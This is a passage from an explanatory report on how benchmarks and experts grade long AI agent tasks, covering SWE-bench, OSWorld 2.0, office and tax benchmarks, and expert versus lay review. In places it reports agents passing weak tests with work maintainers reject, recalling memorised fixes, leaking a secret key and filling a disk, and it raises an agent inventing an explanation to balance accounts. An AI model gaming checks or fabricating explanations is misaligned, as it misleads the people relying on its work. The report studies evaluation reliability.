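METR has suggested that a precise, checkable specification may be one reason why agents do better on MirrorCode than on its time-horizon tasks, though it also notes that AI companies may already train on similar work. An analysis of the time-horizon tasks found little evidence of such effects. GPT-5.4 rated each task on about 25 properties, such as whether an agent could easily check its own score. For each task, the analysis then compared four models' success rate with the rate their time-horizon curves predicted for a task of that length. If checkability made tasks easier than their length suggests, the models should have beaten the prediction on checkable tasks. The effects were small and uncertain, and for one of the three properties that had seemed most promising,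 the estimated effect was the opposite of what was expected. Only one property, whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, reached statistical significance, and it did so barely and on only one of several measures.

This is weak evidence against METR's suggestion. A program can grade every task in the set, so comparing them can't show how agents perform on tasks without an automatic check. The analysis is also about how hard tasks are to do, so even a clear result would not have shown which are hard to judge.

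### Why length and difficulty of checking often go together

How long a task takes doesn't determine whether it can be checked automatically. Factoring the 270-digit number RSA-896 is the same problem whether the search takes an hour or 30 years of processor time, and the statement of Fermat's theorem stays one line long even if its proof grows to 13 million lines. In both cases the specification was complete before the work began.

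The furniture maker's analyst has to work out much of the specification as she goes. An investor who wanted a complete specification in advance would have to settle the open questions first, which would mean doing much of the valuation herself. She would then use the specification only once, whereas a standard for compressed data is worth years of argument because many programs rely on it.

Professional work may also be a biased sample of long tasks. When people could specify a task exactly in advance, as with payroll calculations, they have often written software to do it and stopped paying professionals to do it by hand. The remaining work would then tend to be hard to specify. This explanation is plausible, but none of the experiments here test it. Keles sees a similar pattern within software, where he argues that correctness becomes harder to define the closer a component is to its users.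 He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula.

Most long professional tasks have parts that a program can check. Suppose the furniture maker will earn 440,000 euros a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10%, the company is worth 440,000 / 0.10, or 4.4 million euros, and at 10.7% it is worth about 4.1 million. A program can confirm both divisions, and a proof checker could confirm that the spreadsheet applies the formula correctly throughout. Choosing between 10% and 10.7% requires someone who knows what return buyers expect from a small manufacturer that depends heavily on one customer.

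## Where tests and other automatic checks give the wrong verdict

Most automatic checks are much simpler than a proof checker. They test the work on a few examples or inspect the files it produces. Even a check that runs exactly as intended can pass bad work or reject good work, because it covers only the conditions its author wrote into it.

### How a unit test and an end-state check work

A unit test is a short program that runs one part of a larger program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a programmer fixes the invoice library that returned 425 for 42.5. She adds a unit test that runs the library on a file containing 42.5 and checks that it returns 42.5. The old code fails this test and the new code passes.

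SWE-bench Verified, a standard measure of AI coding ability from 2024 until early 2026, uses tests to grade agents. Each of its 500 tasks gives the agent the code of an open-source project and an issue, which is a report of a bug or a missing feature. The agent edits the code without seeing the tests. The grader then runs two sets of tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other set, called regression tests, passes on the original code and should still pass after the edit, which shows that the agent hasn't broken anything they cover. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

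An end-state check inspects the computer after the agent has finished. If the agent had to book a meeting for Tuesday at 10, a program can read the calendar and look for an event at that time with the right guests. Epoch AI notes that OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, doesn't evaluate the intermediate steps, so an agent isn't penalized for reaching the target state in an unexpected way. But if the agent booking the meeting deleted another one to make room, the program will detect the deletion only if somebody wrote a check for it.

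Both methods compare a few facts with expected values, and both can pass incorrect work or fail correct work. After a change, the invoice library might read 42.5 correctly but turn 1,042.5 into 1, and the unit test would still pass. After a different change, it might return the text "42.50", which is the right amount, and the test would fail because it expects "42.5".

### Code that passed its tests but not its maintainers

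In March 2026 METR published a study of how often maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code, would refuse to merge (accept into the project) changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers came from three projects in the benchmark: the machine learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest.

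The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, where they normally work, without being told which came from people and which from AI. They decided whether to merge each change or ask for changes to it, and gave their main reason if they turned it down. For the main results, they reviewed only changes that had passed the tests, and the researchers counted the rest as rejected. The maintainers were told to ignore missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any, which made the review easier on the AI changes than a real one would have been.

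Reviewers can be inconsistent too. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 changes written by people that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. If the maintainers would merge a model's changes for 34% of issues, its adjusted rate is 50%.

The adjusted merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues, while the maintainers would have merged their changes on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

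The adjustment may be too small. The human-written changes were already part of the projects, so the maintainers may have recognised some of them and accepted them more readily. If so, the true baseline is below 68% and the gap is narrower than 24 points. However, a more lenient standard gave a similar result. When METR accepted any change the maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, about 85% of the human-written changes qualified, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores. Disagreements over finishing touches therefore can't explain most of the gap.

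The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so the larger figure may reflect that person's standards as much as the project itself.

The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the issue or contained bugs, and others because they broke code elsewhere in the project. They rejected a third group that worked but was badly written, for example because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A change in this third group is a false pass only if the specification called for code the project could merge, and not just a fix for the bug.

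The reasons also differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more passing changes that failed to do the job. Claude Opus 4 had fewer changes that failed the tests and more whose only fault was poor code, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality. An evaluator who looked only at test scores would have overestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement and missed most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

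METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of passing the review. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises the work in response to comments before it is merged. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the code-quality complaints. The study therefore measures how much a test score overstates the share of issues an agent can resolve without help, not what the agent could achieve with a reviewer's comments.

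The newest model in the study is also more than a year old. The researchers found weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5, but this difference shrank and became statistically insignificant when they included only models that had been the best at their release. The gap for current models could therefore be larger or smaller than 24 points.

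Changing the grader can alter other measures even more. On these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because most of the tasks fall within a narrow range of lengths.

METR reported a smaller, earlier study in August 2025. Its staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model often wrote code that worked but wasn't usable as it stood, because it lacked adequate tests or had problems with formatting and general quality. The later study is more reliable because it used 95 issues, real maintainers and a human baseline. But it provides less evidence about long tasks, because people had solved its issues by changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study.

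### Tests that reject valid fixes

The maintainers also checked briefly for the opposite error. They reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. OpenAI found problems far more often when it examined 138 of the benchmark's tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks.

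The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that a fix could pass only if it was written one way. One such task comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user had filed an issue saying that Pylint's diagrams leave out type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this added a function, `get_annotation`, and the tests begin by loading it by name. The name appears nowhere in the issue. An agent that corrects the diagrams without adding a function of that name fails at once, because the tests can't load it.

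These tests were fine in their original setting. The programmer wrote them to protect a particular change, and anyone working on Pylint afterwards could see the new function in the code. The tests became unfair only when the benchmark used them to define what every correct fix must look like. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains more generally that such tests can be too strict because the reports and tests in open-source projects come out of long discussions between people and don't always fit together as a self-contained task.

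In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests covered functionality that the description didn't mention. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the agent has to fix a function, `nthroot_mod`, that misses one solution of a certain equation. The original programmer had fixed three separate problems with that function in a single change, and the tests cover all three. Agents often fixed the described problem but failed because they hadn't fixed the other two.

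The figures of one issue in 27 and 59.4% of tasks measure different things. The 59.4% comes from 138 tasks that o3 had trouble with, so unfair tests were likely to be common among them. About 82 of those tasks were flawed, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% also counts tasks whose tests could reject a valid fix, whereas the maintainers looked at particular changes, and an agent can fail a flawed task because its work really is wrong. The sample of 27 issues is also very small. Even if it had been random, which it was not, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%.

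The choice of material also explains why the two studies emphasize opposite errors. The maintainers mostly reviewed changes that had passed the tests, so the errors they could find were mostly false passes. The audit examined tasks that o3 often failed, so it was more likely to find false rejections. It would probably have missed a task with very lenient tests, because o3 would have passed it every time. Both errors can be common in the same benchmark, and an evaluator who knows both rates can correct the average score for them.

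Another reason OpenAI abandoned the benchmark is that its projects are public, and all the leading models OpenAI tested had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. This compounds the problem of overly strict tests, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass them, while one that works only from the description is likely to fail. For example, one task from Django, a framework for building websites, requires a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced a parameter of that name in about the right version. A rising score may therefore reflect better memory of the benchmark instead of better programming.

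If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible without such knowledge, no agent could honestly score above about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding tasks from the data company Scale AI.

OpenAI later retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, and it estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. It used an automated filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks among the 731 public ones, then had those tasks reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents inspected each task and a researcher made the final judgment, marking 200 as broken. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they marked 249 as broken.

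The faults again included overly strict tests and requirements missing from the description, and some descriptions pointed agents towards the wrong behaviour. The reviewers also found tests that checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the whole benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents, the largest difference between the two reviews. This may be because a reviewer can find an unfair test by reading what is there, but has to work out what a complete fix would involve to notice that a test is missing.

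The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, passing every sound task would give a score of only 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. An evaluator can't tell from the score whether the model benefited from tests that were too lenient, guessed what the hidden tests checked, or remembered the original fix.

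### Tasks on a computer desktop

End-state checks have the same problems outside programming. *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim by finding receipts in the user's email, matching them with bank charges and filling in a form on an old expenses website. The researchers run their own copies of such websites, so a program can read the stored data when the agent has finished. The program checks an average of 27 points per task. An AI judge decides points that are hard to check with a program, such as whether an email suits its context, but these account for only about 12% of the total score.

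Epoch AI says the benchmark reports the share of tasks in which an agent passes every point, and a partial score for the points it passes. In the researchers' own runs, the best model completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%.

The researchers looked for false passes and false rejections before they released the tasks. Two people did each task from beginning to end, a coding agent wrote tests for the scoring, and several AI agents attempted the task. To find false passes, the researchers searched for ways to earn credit without doing what the user asked. For example, if the user wants the shortest walking route and the program checks only the places along it, a driving route could pass. To find false rejections, they looked for acceptable results that lost points over harmless differences in format. They loosened the check when the acceptable variants were limited, and otherwise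 made the instructions more precise or dropped the task.

Dropping such tasks makes the scores more trustworthy but changes what the benchmark measures. Work with many acceptable results is the hardest to check with a program, so it is the most likely to be dropped. Programs that agree well with people on the remaining tasks may not do so on jobs like the furniture maker's valuation.

A program also misses damage it has no check for. One agent in the study successfully uploaded a project to a code-hosting site but exposed a secret access key in one of the files. Another downloaded 372 MB of audio to a computer with about 398 MB of free space and filled the disk. Yuan and colleagues caught these cases with safety checks, which they report separately from the completion score. Most clients would consider a leaked key a good reason to reject the work.

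Careful preparation reduces these errors but doesn't remove them. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind both versions of OSWorld, spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing the first version in 2024. The lab later collected about 300 reported problems.

Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Grades the Graders?* that some of the checking programs in OSWorld 2.0 are still too crude. They work at Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in the comparison because it builds its own training tasks and verifiers. Their main example is task 010, in which the agent reads emails, finds an approval letter among decoys and compiles a checklist across ten files. The program makes a single comparison with a reference file and gives a score of 0 or 1. On the public leaderboard, a leading model scored 0 and two weaker models scored 1.

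The reversed ranking is weak evidence on its own. A model that is better on average can still fail a task that a weaker one completes, and Shi and colleagues don't show that the leading model's checklist was acceptable. Their complaint about lost information is stronger, because a model could score 0 for one wrong entry or for doing no work at all.

Yuan and colleagues describe the strictness as part of the task, writing that task 010 requires an exact final state or format and penalises agents that skip verification. This is a reasonable standard for a checklist that somebody will rely on without checking it again, but it fits poorly with their case for partial scores. They criticise the pass/fail scoring of the first OSWorld for giving the same score to an agent that achieved nothing and one that missed only a last check, and the single comparison in task 010 does the same.

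The Scale researchers make a similar complaint about task 018, where the agent schedules a meeting by email and calendar. They say a small difference in formatting or timing reduces the score to zero. Whether that is a false rejection depends on the difference. A capital letter in the event's title is harmless, but a start time that is ten minutes off is not if the guests have been told 10 o'clock.

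The OSWorld team appears to have published no direct reply to the Scale article of September 2. It corrects the benchmark by issuing new releases, but the August 2026 release came before the article, so it can't be a response to it. Steel.dev, a site that tracks results, notes that the August release changed both tasks and grading, so its results are not comparable with those from the June release. The highest score on the site is a partial score of 77.9%, for Claude Fable 5.1, from a run in which Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading.

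### Testing a check with deliberate mistakes

Shi and colleagues also tested 603 checking programs that they had generated with coding models. All of the programs gave full marks to a correct reference answer. For 38 tasks, the researchers then changed the most important number in the finished document and ran the programs again.

None of the 38 programs failed the altered document, and 25 still gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the wrong number but deducted between 0.4% and 10.7% of the score, because the number was one item among many. If the furniture maker's memo put the company's value at 44 million euros instead of 4.4 million, a program of this kind would still give it at least 89%.

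The first test was almost certain to miss this weakness, because giving a program a correct answer can reveal a false rejection but never a false pass. A program that gave full marks to everything would have done just as well. Altering the answer tests for false passes. Scale has something to gain from promoting this method, but the poor results here are for its own programs. Coding models wrote those programs, so the experiment doesn't show that programs audited by people, such as those in OSWorld 2.0, would do equally badly.

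The method also needs someone who knows which number matters most. The headline figure in a valuation is easy to find, but it takes more knowledge to see that a small change in the discount rate does more harm than a large one in the stationery budget. Deciding how heavily to penalize a serious error is a separate part of designing the rubric.

### Revising a program until it agrees with experts

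*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese technology company Baidu, contains 100 office tasks that took people an average of 2.32 hours. An agent has to produce or edit documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and programs score the finished files. The team built these programs by repeatedly comparing them with experts' judgments.

Each program starts with a rubric. A language model drafts the criteria, and experts remove vague ones, add important ones that are missing and adjust the weights. A coding agent turns the rubric into a program, then compares the two for mismatches. The experts review the program's logic item by item, and if a criterion is too subjective for a program to check, they reword it in terms of something observable in the file. The coding agent then rewrites the program.

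Next, the experts score files that AI agents have produced, and they do this without using the program. The program scores the same files. The researchers then compare the two sets of scores criterion by criterion, because opposite errors can cancel out in the totals.

Each disagreement has to be traced to a cause, because the cause determines what needs changing. The table lists the four causes that Zhou and colleagues distinguish, with invented examples from a task where the agent calculates net pay in a payroll spreadsheet.

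| Cause of the disagreement | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the program | The program skips the last employee | Correct the program |
| Ambiguous criterion | "Show net pay separately" could mean a new column or a new sheet | Rewrite the criterion |
| Experts interpret the criterion differently | One accepts amounts rounded to whole yuan and another doesn't | Agree on a standard |
| Several valid solutions | The agent enters correct amounts, but the program looks for formulas | Accept both |

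Only the first cause is purely a programming problem. The others require someone to decide what counts as acceptable, so the comparison improves the specification as well as the program. The researchers repeat the cycle until the program's scores are "sufficiently aligned" with the experts' judgment. After that, the program can grade any number of agents without an expert, and it gives the same file the same score every time.

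Accepting more solutions can create new false passes. A program that accepts typed amounts instead of formulas will also accept a spreadsheet whose net pay doesn't change when somebody corrects a salary. The cycle may also miss solutions that the agents in the comparison never tried, so a later agent could lose points for a sensible new payroll layout. Testing the program on deliberately altered files and fresh samples graded by experts would help find these errors.

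The benchmark's human results give some reason to suspect that errors remain. At least two office workers did each task, and a senior expert checked every submission and sent it back for revision until it was satisfactory. But the submissions with the highest program score for each task averaged only 27.8 points out of 100, and for 29% of the tasks even the best one scored zero. The best AI model averaged 17.9.

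A file that an expert has accepted can still deserve a low score. Zhou and colleagues say that the experts couldn't check every detail when they accepted files, and the program deducts points for unintended changes to the original file, which are easy to overlook. But the program may also be rejecting files that a client would use. If experts scored the human submissions that got zero criterion by criterion, as they did with the AI agents' files, the results would show how many of those zeros are false rejections.

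## What domain experts know that the task description leaves out

Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to sell it. She asks whether closing the sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. An AI agent correctly concludes that with either date she would keep a tax break on up to $250,000 of her profit. It doesn't mention that the tax break would lapse around the end of August 2027.

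The case comes from the tax tasks that Finley and colleagues added to *DAYJOB* in October 2026 for Surge AI, which supplies AI developers with expert-made data and tests. OpenAI's Astra left out the deadline in all five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus included it in all five.

### The two-of-five-years rule

According to US tax guidance in the IRS's *Topic no. 701, Sale of your home*, a seller can generally exclude up to $250,000 of profit from taxable income if she owned the home, and lived in it as her main home, for at least two of the five years before the sale. Because the five years are counted back from the date of sale, each month that Anna waits to sell replaces a month when she lived in the condo with one when she lived elsewhere. The table assumes that she had lived there for many years and left at the end of August 2024.

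| Sale at the end of | Five-year window starts at the end of | Months she lived there in the window | Keeps the tax break |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | October 2021 | 34 | Yes |
| January 2027 | January 2022 | 31 | Yes |
| August 2027 | August 2022 | 24 | Yes, just |
| October 2027 | October 2022 | 22 | No |

A January closing leaves seven months to spare, which a collapsed deal and a slow market could use up. At a tax rate of 15%, losing the exclusion on $250,000 of profit would cost Anna $37,500.

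The agent evidently knew the rule, because it applied it correctly to both dates. Nolo, a legal publisher, explains the same rule to homeowners and advises them to keep track of the time and sell before it runs out. A good tax adviser also routinely asks what happens if the client's plan is delayed.

A grader without that habit could look up the rule, confirm that both dates satisfy it and pass the work. That verdict is defensible if the work only had to answer Anna's question. But people pay advisers partly to point out problems they didn't know to ask about, and by that standard the work should have failed.

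Once an expert has written "warns Anna that the exclusion lapses around the end of August 2027" on the list of criteria, anyone who can read the memo can check it. It takes expertise to know that the criterion belongs there and when it would be wrong. For instance, members of the armed forces or the Foreign Service on extended duty can suspend the five-year period for up to ten years.

Calculation appears to be the smaller part of the difficulty in corporate tax. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), calculations were the easiest category for nearly every model, with a top score of about 88%. No model scored above 74% on preparing forms and filings, or on deciding which rules and rulings apply.

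### What a profession expects

A person who asks for a summary of a court case rarely explains what it should contain. For *ExpertLongBench*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) worked with legal experts to list what lawyers need from one. The summary has to identify the cause of action (the legal ground for suing), the statute or constitutional provision behind it, and the remedy the plaintiff seeks. The full list averages 26 items per case. A lawyer looking for a precedent would notice if the remedy were missing, but a newspaper reader might not, and could be happy with a summary that explained who won and why.

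Knowing which items an answer should cover isn't always enough to grade it. In 2025, Ruan and colleagues tested models on 11 tasks in law, medicine, chemistry and other fields. The models wrote something relevant for more than 67% of the required items, but the best model scored only 26.8% on a measure that combines how much of its content was correct with how much of the required content it supplied. A grader who checked only that each expected topic appeared would have passed a lot of incorrect work.

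### Which errors matter

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a medical benchmark from 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. Board-certified doctors, most of them specialists, rated each action on a scale that covered how far its benefit outweighed its harm and how badly a patient could suffer if the doctor wrongly took or omitted that action.

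Between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, depending on the AI system. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

A careful grader with no medical training could check every sentence of the advice against a textbook, find them all true, and still miss most of the severe errors, because those errors are things the advice leaves out. Anna's memo has the same kind of fault. *IatroBench* (2026) also found more harm from omissions than from wrong advice in all six models it covers, though this is weaker evidence because the benchmark was designed to study omissions and an AI model did the scoring.

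Severity ratings also keep a grader from just counting mistakes. A plan with three slightly long follow-up intervals is safer than one that omits an antibiotic for a spreading infection, but a layperson might rank the second plan higher because it has fewer mistakes.

### Several sound answers

Experts can also recognise good work that looks different from what they would have done. Wu and colleagues' rubrics, for example, mark some medical actions as acceptable alternatives.

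One engineering task in *OfficeTown*, a benchmark of office work (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026), requires an agent to produce two clearly different designs for a fixture, a device that holds a part in place while somebody works on it. This is harder to judge because many pairs of designs would do, so no single drawing can serve as the answer key. An engineer can tell whether the designs hold the part in two different ways or are one design drawn twice. She also knows that, however attractive the pictures are, an acceptable design must fit the equipment, leave room for inspection and come with calculations that a colleague can repeat.

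The part already has pin holes that a designer might use to position it, but the files don't show whether the holes are suitable. An engineer would want the proposal to leave that question open, though a layperson might prefer one that sounded more certain.

### Where errors hide

In an accounting task from the same benchmark, the agent has to explain three differences in a company's books that add up to $1,117.50. One is a $42.50 gap in card payments, and the settlement records and fee details needed to investigate it are missing. An agent could make everything balance by calling the $42.50 a bank fee, but that explanation might be invented. An accountant knows that a balanced total proves little, so she looks at the entry that made it balance and asks for the document that supports it.

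Experience also helps a grader decide which files to open. One *DAYJOB* client, a company that services industrial silos, assumes it operates only in Alabama, but its field dispatch log shows crews working in five states, which could mean tax obligations in several of them. A grader who started from the client's description would have no reason to read the log.

Sometimes the weak point is a single fact that all the later advice depends on. Claude Opus 5.5 assumed without checking that a separating couple weren't legally married, told them so, and based its advice about their retirement accounts on that assumption. The same model had caught Anna's deadline every time, so a grader can't assume that a model with good judgment in one case will show it in the next.

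### What 71 experts changed

Wei and colleagues, from Microsoft and several universities, created their tasks by simulating 23 organisations in which AI models play the staff and delegate work. A language model drafted the grading criteria. Then 71 experts from eight professional fields reviewed 1,051 candidate tasks with 32,274 criteria, and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria.

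That is about one recommendation for every eight criteria. The total includes both corrections of substance and tidying, since experts may merge two overlapping criteria that are both correct, so it isn't an error rate for the model's drafts. The experts were instructed to check whether each criterion was professionally correct, whether anyone could assess it, and whether it ignored valid alternative solutions. They could also add missing requirements. For the tasks, they considered whether the work was realistic, whether the files contained enough information, and whether anything gave away the answer.

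The experts also rated how important each criterion was. A critical failure makes the work essentially invalid or unusable. A major failure substantially affects its intended outcome or its usefulness to a professional. In the furniture maker's valuation, counting the insurance payout as yearly income would be a critical failure. Failing to show how the value changes with the discount rate could be a major one, because even if the figure were sound, the investor couldn't tell how far to rely on it. Two lower classes cover minor deficiencies and optional refinements.

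Some models rank differently by these classes than by average score. GPT-5.6 Terra met 76.5% of the critical requirements by weight, compared with 70.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Terra missed at least one critical requirement in 53.3% of tasks and Opus in 41.4%, so a client would have received usable work from Opus more often. Even GPT-6 Astra, the best model, missed a critical requirement in 84 of 404 tasks, or about 21%.

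There are several reasons for caution about these figures. In the final set, 3,156 of the 4,836 criteria (about 65%) are labeled critical, so the label can't do much to pick out the worst errors. Some of the labels came from a model instead of an expert. Twelve of the 406 final tasks have no human review on record, and the researchers made later changes without another round of human review. The experts reviewed the criteria but not the agents' answers, which GPT-5.5 graded. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the expert review doesn't show how well that grader agrees with people.

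### Experts and laypeople on the same work

Examples of experts catching errors don't prove that laypeople would miss them. Some studies have had both groups evaluate the same work, but used short texts rather than projects that take days.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four doctors rated an AI model's answers to 150 medical questions. By their ratings, 44% of the answers had low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 laypeople rated a mix of AI and doctors' answers without knowing which was which. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. But "low accuracy" included answers that three doctors had marked "maybe" and one had marked "yes", so some may have been doubtful rather than wrong. The result is good evidence that laypeople can't rely on their impression of a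 medical answer, but it doesn't cover laypeople who have time and sources to check one.

Writing shows a similar gap. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 trained writers and three AI models to imitate well-known authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. The writers and 131 laypeople then judged pairs of passages, without knowing which passage came from an AI model. No writer judged their own work. Three writers and five laypeople judged each pair, and the majority decided.

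The experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of 150 pairs, and the laypeople in 44.0%. Agreement on writing quality (kappa) was between 0.41 and 0.67 among experts and between 0.07 and 0.22 among laypeople. The laypeople tended to reward passages that were easy to follow. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences.

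There is no answer key for good writing, and most of the experts came from the same kind of American writing programme, so their agreement may partly reflect shared taste. It still shows that they applied a common standard, while the lay verdicts were close to random. The experts' preference changed when the researchers trained GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Experts then chose the AI passage in 62.2% of pairs, and laypeople chose it in 68.9%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that the training removed clichés and other habits that experts had used to recognise AI writing. Experts who rely on spotting such faults may lose their advantage as models improve, but experts keep the advantage that comes from knowing facts such as a tax deadline.

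The groups also differ in the criteria they write. For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) interviewed five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used services like theirs. Each wrote criteria for judging an AI model's answers to three requests, first from the request alone and then after seeing three answers. Five AI models did the same. The table paraphrases some of the results.

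| Request | Expert | Lay user | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a breakfast cereal | Under 20% of the daily value for added sugar, at least 10% for fibre and for protein | List every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assess the potential impact of the added sugar |
| Advise on weight loss | Don't include specific diets such as keto or intermittent fasting | Give examples of high-protein, low-sugar foods | Advise against harmful or unsustainable diets |
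| Respond to a pupil's algebra mistake | Explain that the pupil divided instead of subtracting | Point out anything wrong and ask questions to re-teach it | Use correct notation and step-by-step calculations |

The AI model's criterion on weight loss is sensible, but unlike the dietitian's, it works only if the grader already knows which diets are harmful. Lay users cared more than the others about layout and plain language. Experts can neglect these, so lay users' criteria are a useful addition when the work is for the public.

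After seeing the answers, all three groups wrote criteria about features the answers contained. This is a reason to have experts write criteria before they see any work, especially when the worst errors are omissions. The study was small and its answers were short, so it supports the general pattern better than any precise comparison.

AI models are another alternative to experts, besides laypeople. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares crowd workers and AI models at sorting texts into categories. The crowd workers agreed with human coders less than the AI models did, even on texts where the coders agreed well with each other.

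### The limits of experts

Expert time is expensive. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI graders, puts the cost of an oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour. At that price, the 12,747 ratings Wu and colleagues collected would have cost about $106,000, even at only one minute each. Ruan and colleagues' experts spent more than ten hours writing the rubric for legal summaries alone. A benchmark can spread such costs over many models (Wu and colleagues tested 49 AI systems), but a client with one deliverable has to pay for the whole review.

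Experts also miss things. Wu and colleagues asked 101 practising general physicians to write plans for six cases each, two without AI and four with the option of using it. The physicians did better when they could use AI, but they often left out useful steps it had suggested and still scored below many AI systems working alone. A doctor who omits a step from her own plan may not notice that it is missing from someone else's. The study didn't test this, and it may be easier to spot a gap in a finished plan than to write a complete one. Still, being an expert guarantees little, since all 101 physicians were board-certified and their answers fell short of a standard set mostly by specialists.

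Even specialists can be poor graders. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts judged answers to exam questions, and the researchers discarded one expert's judgments because they differed from the others' on a set of control questions. Knowing an answer's source can also influence experts. In Shekar and colleagues' study, experts rated AI answers significantly higher when they didn't know the source.

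Some of what experts know is local convention. The dietitian's limit on added sugar uses the percentages printed on American food labels. Another dietitian required advice on Crohn's disease to set a fluid goal in ounces equal to half the patient's weight in pounds. A grader who applied that rule of thumb strictly would reject sound advice that used another method and reached a different amount. Having experts from different countries or employers review the criteria can expose such conventions, but it costs more.

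A long task may also extend beyond any one expert's field. In one *DAYJOB* case, a household has Polish employment and property records and a history of cryptocurrency trades. An American tax specialist might be able to judge the US return but have to rely on someone else for the Polish documents. If each reviewer checks only the part she knows, they can all miss an error in how the parts fit together.

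The label "domain expert" can hide gaps in graders' expertise. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), about software that writes research surveys, used three experts with AI backgrounds to assess surveys on 30 topics, nine of them outside computer science. The researchers state that they didn't recruit a specialist for every topic or ask the three to verify every technical claim. Readers need that information to interpret the scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, calls for evaluators to disclose how many graders they used, the graders' qualifications and affiliations, and how well the graders agreed.

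Some of the companies arguing that experts are necessary have a commercial interest in the claim. Surge AI maintains that only people working at the frontier of a field can build a test that still challenges the best models, and it sells access to such people. So does Mercor, which produced *The AI Productivity Index* (2025), a set of expert-written tasks that take an average of 2.7 hours. Scale AI, which sells training data, published a survey in which clinicians said that tasks that look mechanical to outsiders require a lot of judgment.

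A commercial interest can affect which examples a company publishes and how it presents them, though it doesn't make the claim false. Surge AI describes an insurance claim in which AI models placed a house inside a storm's hail zone although the map showed it outside. The company compares the models with an experienced claims adjuster, but anyone who looked at the map could have caught that mistake. The example is better evidence that graders should open the source files than that they need to be experts. Anna's case supports the company's claim better, because a layperson could look up the rule, confirm both of her dates and still not think to ask about a third date.

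## How expert judgment is written into a scoring rubric

An expert who turns a point like Anna's August 2027 deadline into a criterion still has to decide how to word it, how much it counts and what happens when the work misses it. Several of the choices made in building a rubric can change the verdict on the same work.

### Choosing the task and listing what it needs

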